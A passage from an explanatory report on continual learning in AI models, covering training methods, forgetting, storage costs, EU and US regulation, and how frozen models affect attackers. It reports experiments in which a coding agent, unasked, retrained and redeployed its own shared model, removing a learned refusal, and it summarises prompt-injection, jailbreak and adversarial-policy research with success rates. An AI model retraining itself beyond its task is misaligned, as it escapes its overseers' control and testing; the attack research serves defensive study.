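| Patel, June 2025: not solved within the next few years | Around 2028 or later | Holding so far |
| Douglas: solved satisfyingly in 2026 | End of 2026 | Not met in any flagship on public evidence |
| Musk, February 2026: Grok 4.20 improves weekly through use | From February 2026 | Upgrades reported, learning in the weights unconfirmed |
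| Amodei, February 2026: good chance of a solution in a year or two | February 2027 to February 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, February 2026: roughly even odds of an AI as good as a human editor after six months on the job, within one to three years | February 2027 to February 2029 | Open |

Douglas's forecast has a few weeks left, but well into 2026 people in the field still described continual learning as a problem yet to be solved. In August, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel described what would change once it worked. In September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked three AI researchers why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave a failure to solve continual learning as one possible reason. Millidge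 thought the scenario unlikely, but probably wouldn't have mentioned it if the problem had already been solved.

The forecast could still prove correct if a laboratory has solved the problem without announcing it, or if Douglas would accept long context windows and good notes as "satisfying", a word loose enough to include them. On the narrower question for overseers, nobody has yet shown that a flagship model's weights learn from users after release.

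### Nested Learning and continual learning as a service

These efforts draw partly on Nested Learning, a method Google published in November 2025. It arranges a model's weights in layers that change at different speeds, an idea borrowed from the brain's fast and slow rhythms. The fast layers update as soon as new information arrives, while the slow ones hold steady so that the model retains what it learned earlier. Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks. But HOPE has only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made the model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the method would be enough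 on its own. If it did work at full size, the weights would change while the model was answering, with no pause for anyone to test them.

*CLaaS*, short for continual learning as a service (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), presents a prototype that is closer to something a company could install today. It sits behind an ordinary chat API, so an existing agent can use it after changing one line of code. One chip answers requests while another trains on the recorded conversations. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which the system loads into the running model. Since each real situation happens only once, the system keeps recent conversations in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. That departs from the on-policy rule, so the software multiplies each old example's effect on training by the ratio of its probability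 under the new model to its probability under the old one. In the Tab example above, this factor would be 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, which cancels the tenfold error. Even with this correction, one training method improved as conversations stayed in the buffer for up to 25 updates but became unstable when they stayed longer.

Fallah and colleagues tested the prototype on Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model that had to follow complicated rules while another AI model generated arguments for breaking them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B trained on 100 scenarios, split into five groups of 20, one group at a time. "Forgetting" in the table is the average drop from Qwen3-8B's best score on an earlier group to its final score on the same group.

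| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting, in points | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation, which learns from written feedback | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

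Every method that changed the weights helped, but putting examples in the context window did not help at all. This counts only somewhat against Amodei's view that context may be enough, because an 8-billion-weight model probably uses its context much less effectively than a flagship model does. The task was also unusually well suited to training, because software could check automatically whether the model had followed the rules, whereas Cursor has to guess from users' behaviour whether an edit was good.

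### When an agent retrains its own model

Somebody decided that the model should learn in each of these systems, but not in the experiments that the security company Irregular reported in September 2026. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a setup that a company might plausibly run on its own machines, in which one downloadable model powered both an application and the coding agent that maintained the application.

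Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application handle their requests correctly. The instructions did not mention training. The agent traced the errors to the shared model, retrained it and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and every later copy of the agent.

The result depended heavily on the circumstances. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application. Capable models sometimes proposed it without any hint in the task or the code, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiments show that this can happen when agents have broad permissions, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary companies.

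The side effects are more worrying than the repair. Irregular showed that a model retrained in this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, the retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service that ran on the shared model, including those unrelated to the original complaint.

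An agent that reaches Claude or GPT-6 through an API can't do this, because the weights are on the provider's computers. The developers' own coding agents may be able to if they can reach both the weights and the software that deploys them. Whether a deployment stays frozen then depends partly on what its agents have permission to change. Irregular recommends that organisations decide explicitly whether an agent's task includes modifying the model, and that they evaluate and approve any retrained model before deploying it.

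## What pushes deployment toward continual learning, and what holds it back?

A frozen model's knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as its training ends. Prices, laws and software libraries change, but the model keeps giving the old answers until its developer replaces it or gives it a way to look things up. Web search solves much of this problem, so stale facts alone are a fairly weak reason to train a model during deployment, and developers have better ones.

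### What developers and customers would gain

Repeated mistakes are harder to fix with a search engine. An assistant that misreads a company's invoices on Monday will misread them the same way on Friday, unless someone writes down the correction and the software puts it into the context window. Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram told Sequoia Capital in an interview that a poor grasp of new and changing contexts, such as a particular job, limits today's models more than a lack of raw intelligence does. Engram hopes to sell a solution, but many customers would probably agree with Lin.

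Stephanie Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that customers also have to pay for the same in-session learning again in the next session. An agent that reads 500,000 tokens of company files before each of ten daily tasks reads 5 million tokens a day, most of them the same as the day before.

Live use gives developers cheap training data, such as the suggestions that Cursor's users accept or reject. A competitor with equally good engineers but fewer users can't easily buy such data. If learning from it improves the product, the product attracts more users, who supply more data.

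*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is widespread, someone will release open-source agents whose updates have no limit. If those agents were much more capable than cautious ones, companies might give up the bounded, readable updates they prefer. So far the competitive pressure looks modest, since Cursor's published gains from live training were small.

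Continual learning may be most valuable in AI research. An agent that spent months on one research project could learn which experiments tend to fail and choose better ones, and its work would speed up the development of its successor. The developer could profit from such an agent without selling access to it.

### Why networks forget

Training a finished network on new material often damages what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a network with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, that multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does when both weights are 1. Its new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now outputs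 4 on the old task instead of 2.

The network had enough capacity for both tasks, because w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both. Training on a mixture of old and new examples would find those weights, because whenever a step towards the new answer made the old one worse, the old examples would produce an error and training would correct it. Training on new examples alone doesn't measure errors on the old task, so it doesn't correct them.

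The same thing happens in a large network. Let L_old be the error on the old tasks, L_new the error on the new data and η the size of a training step. One step on the new data changes the old error by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

The old tasks improve if the dot product is positive, meaning that the two errors fall when the weights move in similar directions, and get worse if it is negative. Each weight in a language model contributes to many abilities, so an update that helps with invoices may well harm something unrelated, such as the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

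The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. It requires extra computing and the old data. Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, as the CLaaS prototype did. Chan considers forgetting less of a problem than it used to be, partly because of these methods and partly because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks. But Chan notes that most fixes, including adapters, work for a single step and do not build up over many steps.

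*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a 48-layer language model seven tasks in a row. They stored the new knowledge in a shared adapter, in a fresh adapter for each task that they then merged into the model, or in a separate memory table. With either kind of adapter, the model's internal representations drifted further as it learned more tasks. With the table, the drift levelled off after the first task, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. People could also inspect and reverse the changes to the table's rows. However, the model learned the new tasks less well with the table, and the stored tasks interfered with one another so much that it forgot as much about earlier ones as it did with the shared adapter.

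A developer may be able to spot a bad training method early. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that when a training method left a larger accuracy gap after the model had learned one fact, the model tended to retain less after learning twenty (correlation −0.68). Training on varied examples of a fact left smaller gaps than repeating a single statement of it.

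### Which method works depends on what changes

Forgetting is only half of the problem, because a model that never forgets can't correct an outdated belief. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model under four kinds of change. In most of the tests, the model was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. It went through a series of stages, and after each one the researchers tested it on all of them. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after learning stages 1 to i, and there are K stages, the average effect of later learning on earlier stages is

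BWT = [ Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)) ] / (K − 1), summed over k = 1 to K − 1

BWT stands for backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. Two of the eight methods changed only text. GEPA rewrites the system prompt, and ACE keeps a playbook of lessons. Others, such as GRPO and SDFT, changed the weights. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and SDFT is a form of self-distillation that uses the previous version of the model as the new version's teacher.

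| What changes | Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, the only method to finish all three at or above its starting scores | GEPA, which gained almost 40% on finance and lost nearly all of it after biology |
| Some facts | Monthly copies of Wikipedia, November 2025 to February 2026 | GRPO, which learned some new facts without losing old ones | SDFT, whose score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
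| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT, which reached about 62% on future years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE |
| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | Chains of linked steps in an email app | ACE and ordinary fine-tuning, the two methods tried | Neither, though both were near zero on ten-step chains |

Self-distillation pulls a model towards its earlier answers, which helps when those answers were right but hurts when the world has changed. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward. Wikipedia provides one, but a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the annual report, so GRPO often rewarded the wrong reasoning. The 62% should also be read with some caution, because few future years remained to test on by the end of the series.

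The text-only methods also forgot things. GEPA learned the changed facts better than any other method, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26, even though the model's weights stayed the same. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't prevent forgetting, because new instructions in a prompt can also interfere with old knowledge.

The email tests come closest to ordinary work. On three-step chains, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message, a playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40%, but that model was trained on a stronger agent's successes rather than its own experience.

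Larger models may behave differently, particularly when they reason before answering. But a deployed assistant would face all four kinds of change at once, and no method in the comparison handled even the first three well, so developers have good reason to hesitate before letting a flagship model update itself.

### What private weights would cost

If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, a full copy takes up 1 terabyte. The table compares three ways of personalizing the model for each user, assuming about four bytes of text per token for the notes.

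| What each user gets | Storage per user | Storage for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy of all the weights | 1 terabyte | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) |
| An add-on with 0.1% as many weights | 1 gigabyte | 1 petabyte (a thousand terabytes) |
| A million tokens of written notes | 4 megabytes | 4 terabytes |

Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own continually learning model. Storing a full copy for each company would take only 500 terabytes. In another of Chan's scenarios, half of the world's adults, roughly 3 billion people, have a personal assistant that keeps learning. Even storing just a small add-on for each person, instead of a full copy, would take about 3 exabytes. Based on storage alone, private weights become affordable for large companies long before they do for everyone.

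Running the copies costs more than storing them. To produce each token, the chips read the model's weights from memory. If a group of chips reads 50 terabytes a second, one pass through our 1-terabyte model takes 20 milliseconds. When 100 users share the same weights, one pass can produce the next token for all of them. If each user has a private copy, the chips need 100 passes, which take 2 seconds. With add-ons, the chips read the shared terabyte once plus 100 gigabytes of additions, which takes 22 milliseconds. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which narrows the gap between shared weights and private copies but doesn't close it.

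Long contexts also take a lot of memory. A running model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token in its context window. Baseten, which hosts AI models for other companies, warns in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) that this cache can quickly take up more memory than all of the model's weights. If each token needs a quarter of a megabyte, for example, a million-token context takes 250 gigabytes, and four users with full windows need as much memory as a trillion-weight model. Baseten concludes that systems will have to move what they learn from tokens into weights. This argument is weaker if the notes are short and the system retrieves only the relevant ones.

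Another drawback of private weights is that an add-on works only with the model it was trained with. A customer who wanted the newest model would therefore have to retrain the add-on about every two months, whereas the new model could use a file of notes unchanged.

Cursor avoids these costs by training one set of weights for everybody, at the price of learning very little about any one user.

### Customers who need the same answer twice

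Many customers pay for predictability. A bank that has spent weeks testing its software with a particular snapshot of a model does not want an overnight improvement that changes the format of the model's answers. When something goes wrong, engineers also need to rerun the same request on the same weights to find the cause.

Serving old versions of a model is a bigger obstacle than storing them. A developer that saved a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model every five hours would store about 1.75 petabytes a year. But if customers each depended on a different version, the developer would have to serve all of those versions and would lose the savings from customers sharing the same weights.

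Even an improvement can do harm if other systems depend on the old behaviour. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes an imaginary hospital with several linked AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds when monitoring the patient afterwards. The supplier retrains the first system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. If the first system learned continually, the hospital would have to keep checking all the others.

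### How the law treats a changing system

European law lets a system keep learning if its provider has planned for the changes. The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and a new one after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the provider must also have assessed the change at that point.

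CERRE reads this exception as covering online learning from users, as long as the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. In the first section's terms, the law allows bounded updates but not unbounded ones. The provider has some choice in setting these limits, and wider limits allow more learning later but require more assessment at the start.

The line between maintenance and modification is still unclear. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department regularly retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE wants regulators to say whether this counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the department takes on the legal duties of the system's provider, as does any customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system.

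None of these high-risk duties apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the compliance company Modulos, systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers a reason to avoid significant design changes to old systems.

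The exception for learning systems offers little help to developers of general-purpose chatbots. CERRE points out that such a product normally has no conformity assessment, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring its changes. Developers also cannot easily describe live learning as research, because the Act's exemption for research and testing before release excludes testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

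American medical device regulation works on a similar principle. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan can include changes that the software makes automatically. Such plans suit a scanner that adjusts to a hospital's equipment much better than an assistant that might learn anything, because the manufacturer has to plan the changes in advance.

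California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report, rather than seek approval, when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The Act does not define "substantially modified". If a developer updated a model every five hours and compared each version only with the one before it, perhaps no update would qualify as a substantial modification, even if the model changed enormously over a year.

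### Will notes do, or must the weights change?

All of these obstacles are smaller if a system can learn on the job by taking notes. HunterJay argues for this approach in *When Memories Get Good*, calling it "prosaic" continual learning. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as the language a customer prefers, which always stay in its context window. It also writes detailed documentation, which it saves to disk and looks up when necessary.

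HunterJay works out how long this could last with made-up but plausible numbers. Take a context window of a million tokens and reserve half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the remaining 500,000 tokens last

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

HunterJay expects that by then the developer will have released a better model, which can compress the old memories and carry on. With the 66-day median gap between releases in 2026, memories added at 10,000 tokens a day would fill the space about two weeks too early, but at 7,500 a day they would fit until the next release. HunterJay considers 10,000 a day very high, since most memories could point to the documentation. At 1,000 a day, the space would last 500 days.

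Existing memory features fall short of this, which HunterJay attributes to the difficulty of writing good notes. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and predict how the copy will use it. HunterJay sketches an untested way to train models to do this by reinforcement learning. One copy would do a task and write notes, and new copies would use those notes to attempt similar and dissimilar tasks. The reward would depend on how well all of them did, with a penalty for long notes. That penalty could push models towards dense notes that people find hard to read, which would remove much of the advantage for overseers.

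In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that notes can't replace learning in the weights when the task is to develop something really new rather than keep track of information. No set of notes, Byrnes says, would turn a 15-year-old into a leading expert without 20 years of learning. Byrnes also expects that a group of human geniuses sealed off from the world for 100 years would come out with new fields of science, but that language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows.

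The argument rests on a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books. To produce a token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, which requires matrices, so the model has to work out each unfamiliar idea in a later layer than the ideas it depends on. For the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the same weights, and the textbooks are as unfamiliar as before.

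One commenter replies that the model can write down what it has worked out. Those words then enter at the first layer, so the late layers' conclusions reach the early ones. With enough reinforcement learning, a model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers especially well. Byrnes answers that such notes just give the model more text to read, like extra pages in a textbook. He argues that a student's notes help because the student's brain changed during the writing, and that they would be of little use to the student's earlier self.

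Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are relying on intuition about what text can convey in a single pass. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* slightly supports Byrnes, since it found text-only methods insufficient under most kinds of change. But it tested a small model, and HunterJay's argument depends on models clever enough to write good notes. A model solving a hard mathematical problem would not settle the question either, because a proof can combine ideas already in the training data.

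Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people having different jobs in mind. HunterJay is mainly thinking of a model that answers a company's phones, and expects real gains in intelligence to come from the next release. Byrnes is thinking of centuries of science. For most paid office work, notes will probably be enough, especially since frozen models already know a lot about the general subject. AI research is a harder case. The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes suspects that it needs little deep new understanding, because existing fields such as statistics and machine learning still offer plenty of easy improvements.

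Even if Byrnes is right that the weights must change, developers could change them between releases. A developer could collect what its agents discovered, train on it and release the updated model two months later. But Byrnes doubts that language models left to themselves could get useful new concepts into their own weights at all. On this view, they lack the necessary learning algorithm, and releasing models more often would not provide it.

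### Learners in-house, snapshots outside

If some work does need unlimited learning in the weights, developers may not offer it to the public. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls it somewhat unlikely that companies will give everyone access to agents with unbounded, unreadable updates. It describes a future in which companies use such agents mostly internally and share them only with highly trusted partners working on difficult problems such as cancer research. Everyone else would get snapshots of the internal learner, released as often as the company could test them thoroughly. Each snapshot would replace the previous one and use notes and other bounded memory for what it needs to learn on the job.

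The obstacles described above are smaller under this arrangement. One learner that serves a few thousand researchers needs only a few sets of weights. Customers keep a fixed version to test, and if the learner forgets something important, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint before anyone outside notices. The legal burden is also lighter. The EU Act does not list AI research as a high-risk use, and CERRE considers it an open question when internal use becomes "placing on the market". California does regulate internal use to some extent, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

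The largest developers release frozen models every couple of months, which is consistent with the prediction. This is weak evidence, though, because they would do the same if they had no internal learner.

Competition could end this arrangement, as the post describes, if open-source learners became much more useful than frozen snapshots with notes. Regulators might also object to a large gap between what a company uses and what it releases, and press for earlier release or for limits on the internal system. The need for live data could also end the arrangement, because an internal learner can learn from the developer's own work but not from customers' invoices. If learning from customers turned out to matter more than learning from research, developers would have to train on live use, as Cursor already does. If HunterJay is right about research as well as office work, developers may never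 need an unbounded learner, even internally.

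## What do weaker attackers gain when the system stays fixed?

People who try to break a frozen model can make as many attempts as they can afford, all at the same target. Suppose that each attempt works with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Weaker attackers can make up for a lack of skill by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 1,000.

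The 0.5% comes from a public contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. They used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants had not begun to run out of exploits, though being able to switch between scenarios may have helped them.

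Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model with a fixed number of tries against another model succeeded more often when it made them one after another and saw each result than when it made them separately. The advantage grew with the number of tries. Learning from failures works best if the target model has not changed by the next try.

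Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails, and the contestants lost nothing. An attacker who uses a company's API may lose the account if the company notices, but someone who attacks a downloadable model on their own computer risks only time and electricity.

Once an exploit works, the attacker can reuse it and pass it on. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested groups of cooperating AI agents that searched for prompt injections against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries in each. Agents that also ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 9 scenarios when they kept no record of earlier successes, and in 39 when they recorded what had worked and used it in later scenarios. For agents running on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the same change raised the total from 65 to 95.

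### A beginner's program that beat KataGo

The best-documented case of a weak attacker beating a much stronger system comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

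For a given position, KataGo's neural network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. KataGo can also search possible continuations before it moves, adding one position to its analysis with each "visit". It plays like a weak professional without search, but is better than any human beyond about 128 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not give their attacking program direct access to the network's weights. They also assumed the network would not change, which they describe as the common case of a trained model "deployed with static weights".

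Go programs like KataGo usually learn by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead learned by playing against a frozen KataGo, training only on its own moves. Its small network needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's and started with random weights. Since such a network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won more than half of its games, the researchers switched to a later version. Once it could beat the newest version, they raised KataGo's search limit in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

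The attacker also searches before it moves. At its own turns in an imagined continuation, it explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated result after move c, and π(c) is the probability that the attacker's network gives that move. N is roughly the number of positions explored from this point, n(c) is the number explored after move c, and α is a constant. The formula favours moves that look good and moves that the search has explored less. At KataGo's turns, the attacker instead picks a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's own network, so it plans against this particular opponent rather than against good play in general.

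The first attacker exploited a weakness in how KataGo ends games. A Go player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 chip), or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

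The researchers repeated the process against the patched KataGo and found a worse flaw. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a group of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surrounds and captures the group, which usually decides the game. A human of KataGo's strength would easily see the danger. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that networks of this kind judge such loops badly. Loops are very rare in normal games.

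| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Even with a billion visits, KataGo failed to find a winning move in any of the five positions tested from games it had lost.

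Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The finished attacker still plays Go badly. It ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS. It also lost to one of the researchers, a novice whom KataGo would easily beat.

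The attacker is far weaker than KataGo at Go, but the people who developed it were experienced researchers with the equivalent of six years of computing time on a single chip.

Without further training, the attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never played before. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

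People did much better with the idea. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur ("one level below the top amateur ranking", according to the Financial Times), studied the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else was running. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* pointed out that a computer had supplied the plan, but Pelrine carried it out without a computer's help. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

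### How much of this depended on freezing

The search for the flaw needed an opponent that did not change. The attacker trained on about a million games, and its planning relied on predictions from KataGo's own network, which were specific to each version. As the first attacker trained against the newest KataGo, it became worse at beating an older and weaker version, winning only about 22% of those games by the end. In a separate test, attackers did best against whichever version they had trained on. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own vulnerabilities.

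Yet the opponent did change during training. The program that learned the loop attack trained in 28 stages, each with a new version of KataGo or a new amount of search. This caused no trouble because the researchers decided when to move on, which they could do because KataGo's old versions are public and anyone can run a private copy. Even if KataGo's developers had released an update every night, the researchers could have kept training the attacker against the old copy.

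An attacker therefore needs a fixed copy or imitation of the system, but the deployed system itself doesn't have to stay fixed. In a test of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, Wallace and colleagues let their attacking model practise on a simulation. The attacking model then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Outsiders can't copy the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, so whether the provider keeps a snapshot available matters more.

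The flaw depended much less on freezing, because several programs trained by different teams had it. If a server had switched every night between KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, a player who knew the loop attack would probably have kept beating it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retraining KataGo on the attack did not remove the flaw either.

Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before. Having a fixed copy of KataGo let them find the weaknesses, and the discovery was also useful against other Go programs because the programs are similar.

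Exploits in language models also transfer unevenly. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, but they also collected 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models and found that an attack that worked on one often failed on others. Attackers they trained against a target that couldn't adapt did well mainly against that target.

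A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model if it works strongly on the first and if the two models represent text in similar ways. Successive versions of one product are probably more alike than products from rival companies, so many jailbreaks may still work after a company replaces a snapshot with its successor.

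### How the gap in ability affects language models

The Go attacker was trained for a single purpose. Most attackers on language models are people or general-purpose models, and a gap in ability seems to be a real obstacle for them.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attacking models' own refusals. Each attacker then tried to get its target to fulfil 50 harmful requests, using four automated methods that imitate human attackers. The researchers measured general ability by the share of questions that a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the gap is

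δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. The predicted success rate s follows an S-shaped curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b))

For the median target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. These values give the following predictions:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 62% | 80% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | 5% |

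On this curve, people become less effective attackers once models overtake them, including human testers who work for the overseers. Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. They suspect that attacking well depends partly on persuasion.

General ability only partly explains how well a model resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their developer's safety training. In the public contest, a model's ability was only weakly related to its robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both very capable and the easiest to hijack.

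Kurakin and colleagues report newer figures, for models released in 2026. They gave the attacking agents harmless goals, such as making the target use a tool unrelated to its task, so the test would measure whether the target followed planted instructions rather than whether it recognised danger. The table shows in how many of 100 scenarios the attackers succeeded within 150 tries.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
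|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |

The Gemini targets ran without the safeguards Google normally adds, so these rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against Google's products. Even so, the three weaker attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. Zero successes in 100 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and in a further test Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another downloadable model, succeeded against Argon at roughly that rate.

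The bottom row shows that ability doesn't guarantee protection. Kimi K3 does well on standard tests of ability, but even the weakest attacker hijacked it in 91 scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, raising the limit from 150 tries to 320 increased its successes from 13 to 34. Kurakin and colleagues don't report how the weaker attackers would have done with thousands of tries.

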